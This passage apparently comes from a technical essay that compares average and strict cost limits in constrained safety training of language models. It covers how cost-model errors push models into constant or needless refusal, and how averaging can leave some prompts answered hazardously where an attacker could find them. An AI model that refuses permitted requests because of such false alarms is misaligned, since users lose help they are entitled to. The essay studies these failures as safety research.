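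RePULSe offers no guarantee, and each training step takes roughly twice as much computation as in ordinary methods. Zhao and colleagues allowed for this by giving the main model half as many updates. With a weaker KL penalty, training takes longer to converge, so the lost updates mattered more and the ordinary methods did better. The second model is harmful by design, so a developer would have to keep it from leaking.

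### The case for averages

The main practical advantage of an average limit is that the search for λ is simple. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, describe the search for a critically safe language model as "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)". *Certifiable Safe RLHF* limits average cost for a similar reason. It argues that a constraint on every sample would make training brittle and dependent on the worst violation.

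A strict limit can fail badly when the cost model makes mistakes. Suppose the cost model scored the careful answer at +0.1 instead of −1. A strict limit would then forbid careful answers, so the model would always refuse. Under an average limit, the model would still answer carefully 41% of the time and refuse 30% of the time, but 28% of its responses would be hazardous. RePO would fall between the two. Its penalty for a cost of 0.1 would be small at first, but λ would keep rising towards its cap as long as the false alarms continued.

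*Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives an example of such a mistake. A novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the Safe RLHF cost model scores the reply as unsafe even though it recommends calling a locksmith. The paper attributes the error partly to training on comparisons, which force the cost model to score one of two harmless responses above the other. Five responses to a prompt give ten possible comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels. But the loss that Dai and colleagues use has two labels for every comparison. The better explanation may therefore be the cost model's sensitivity to alarming words, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also reports.

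Whether an average limit also prevents needless refusals, as it is supposed to, depends on the errors in the scores. With correct scores, the strict limit in the running example produces slightly fewer refusals than the average limit (8.3% compared with 9.3%), because refusals no longer offset unsafe answers. Letting safe responses offset unsafe ones can make a model both more harmful and more restrictive, as when rescoring refusals raised the shares of both refusals and hazardous answers.

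A developer can keep most of the practical advantages by limiting the average of c⁺ to a small positive number instead of zero. Constant refusal then keeps the average strictly below the limit, so a finite λ exists and the same one-variable search finds it. In the running example, a limit of 0.1 gives 5% hazardous answers at λ = 2.18. Markov's inequality still applies, although it gives only a weak bound on how often responses have costs barely above zero. Hazardous answers can still be unevenly distributed across prompts. An overall rate of 5% could mean that the model gives hazardous answers half the time on one prompt in ten and never on the others, and an attacker would look for those prompts.
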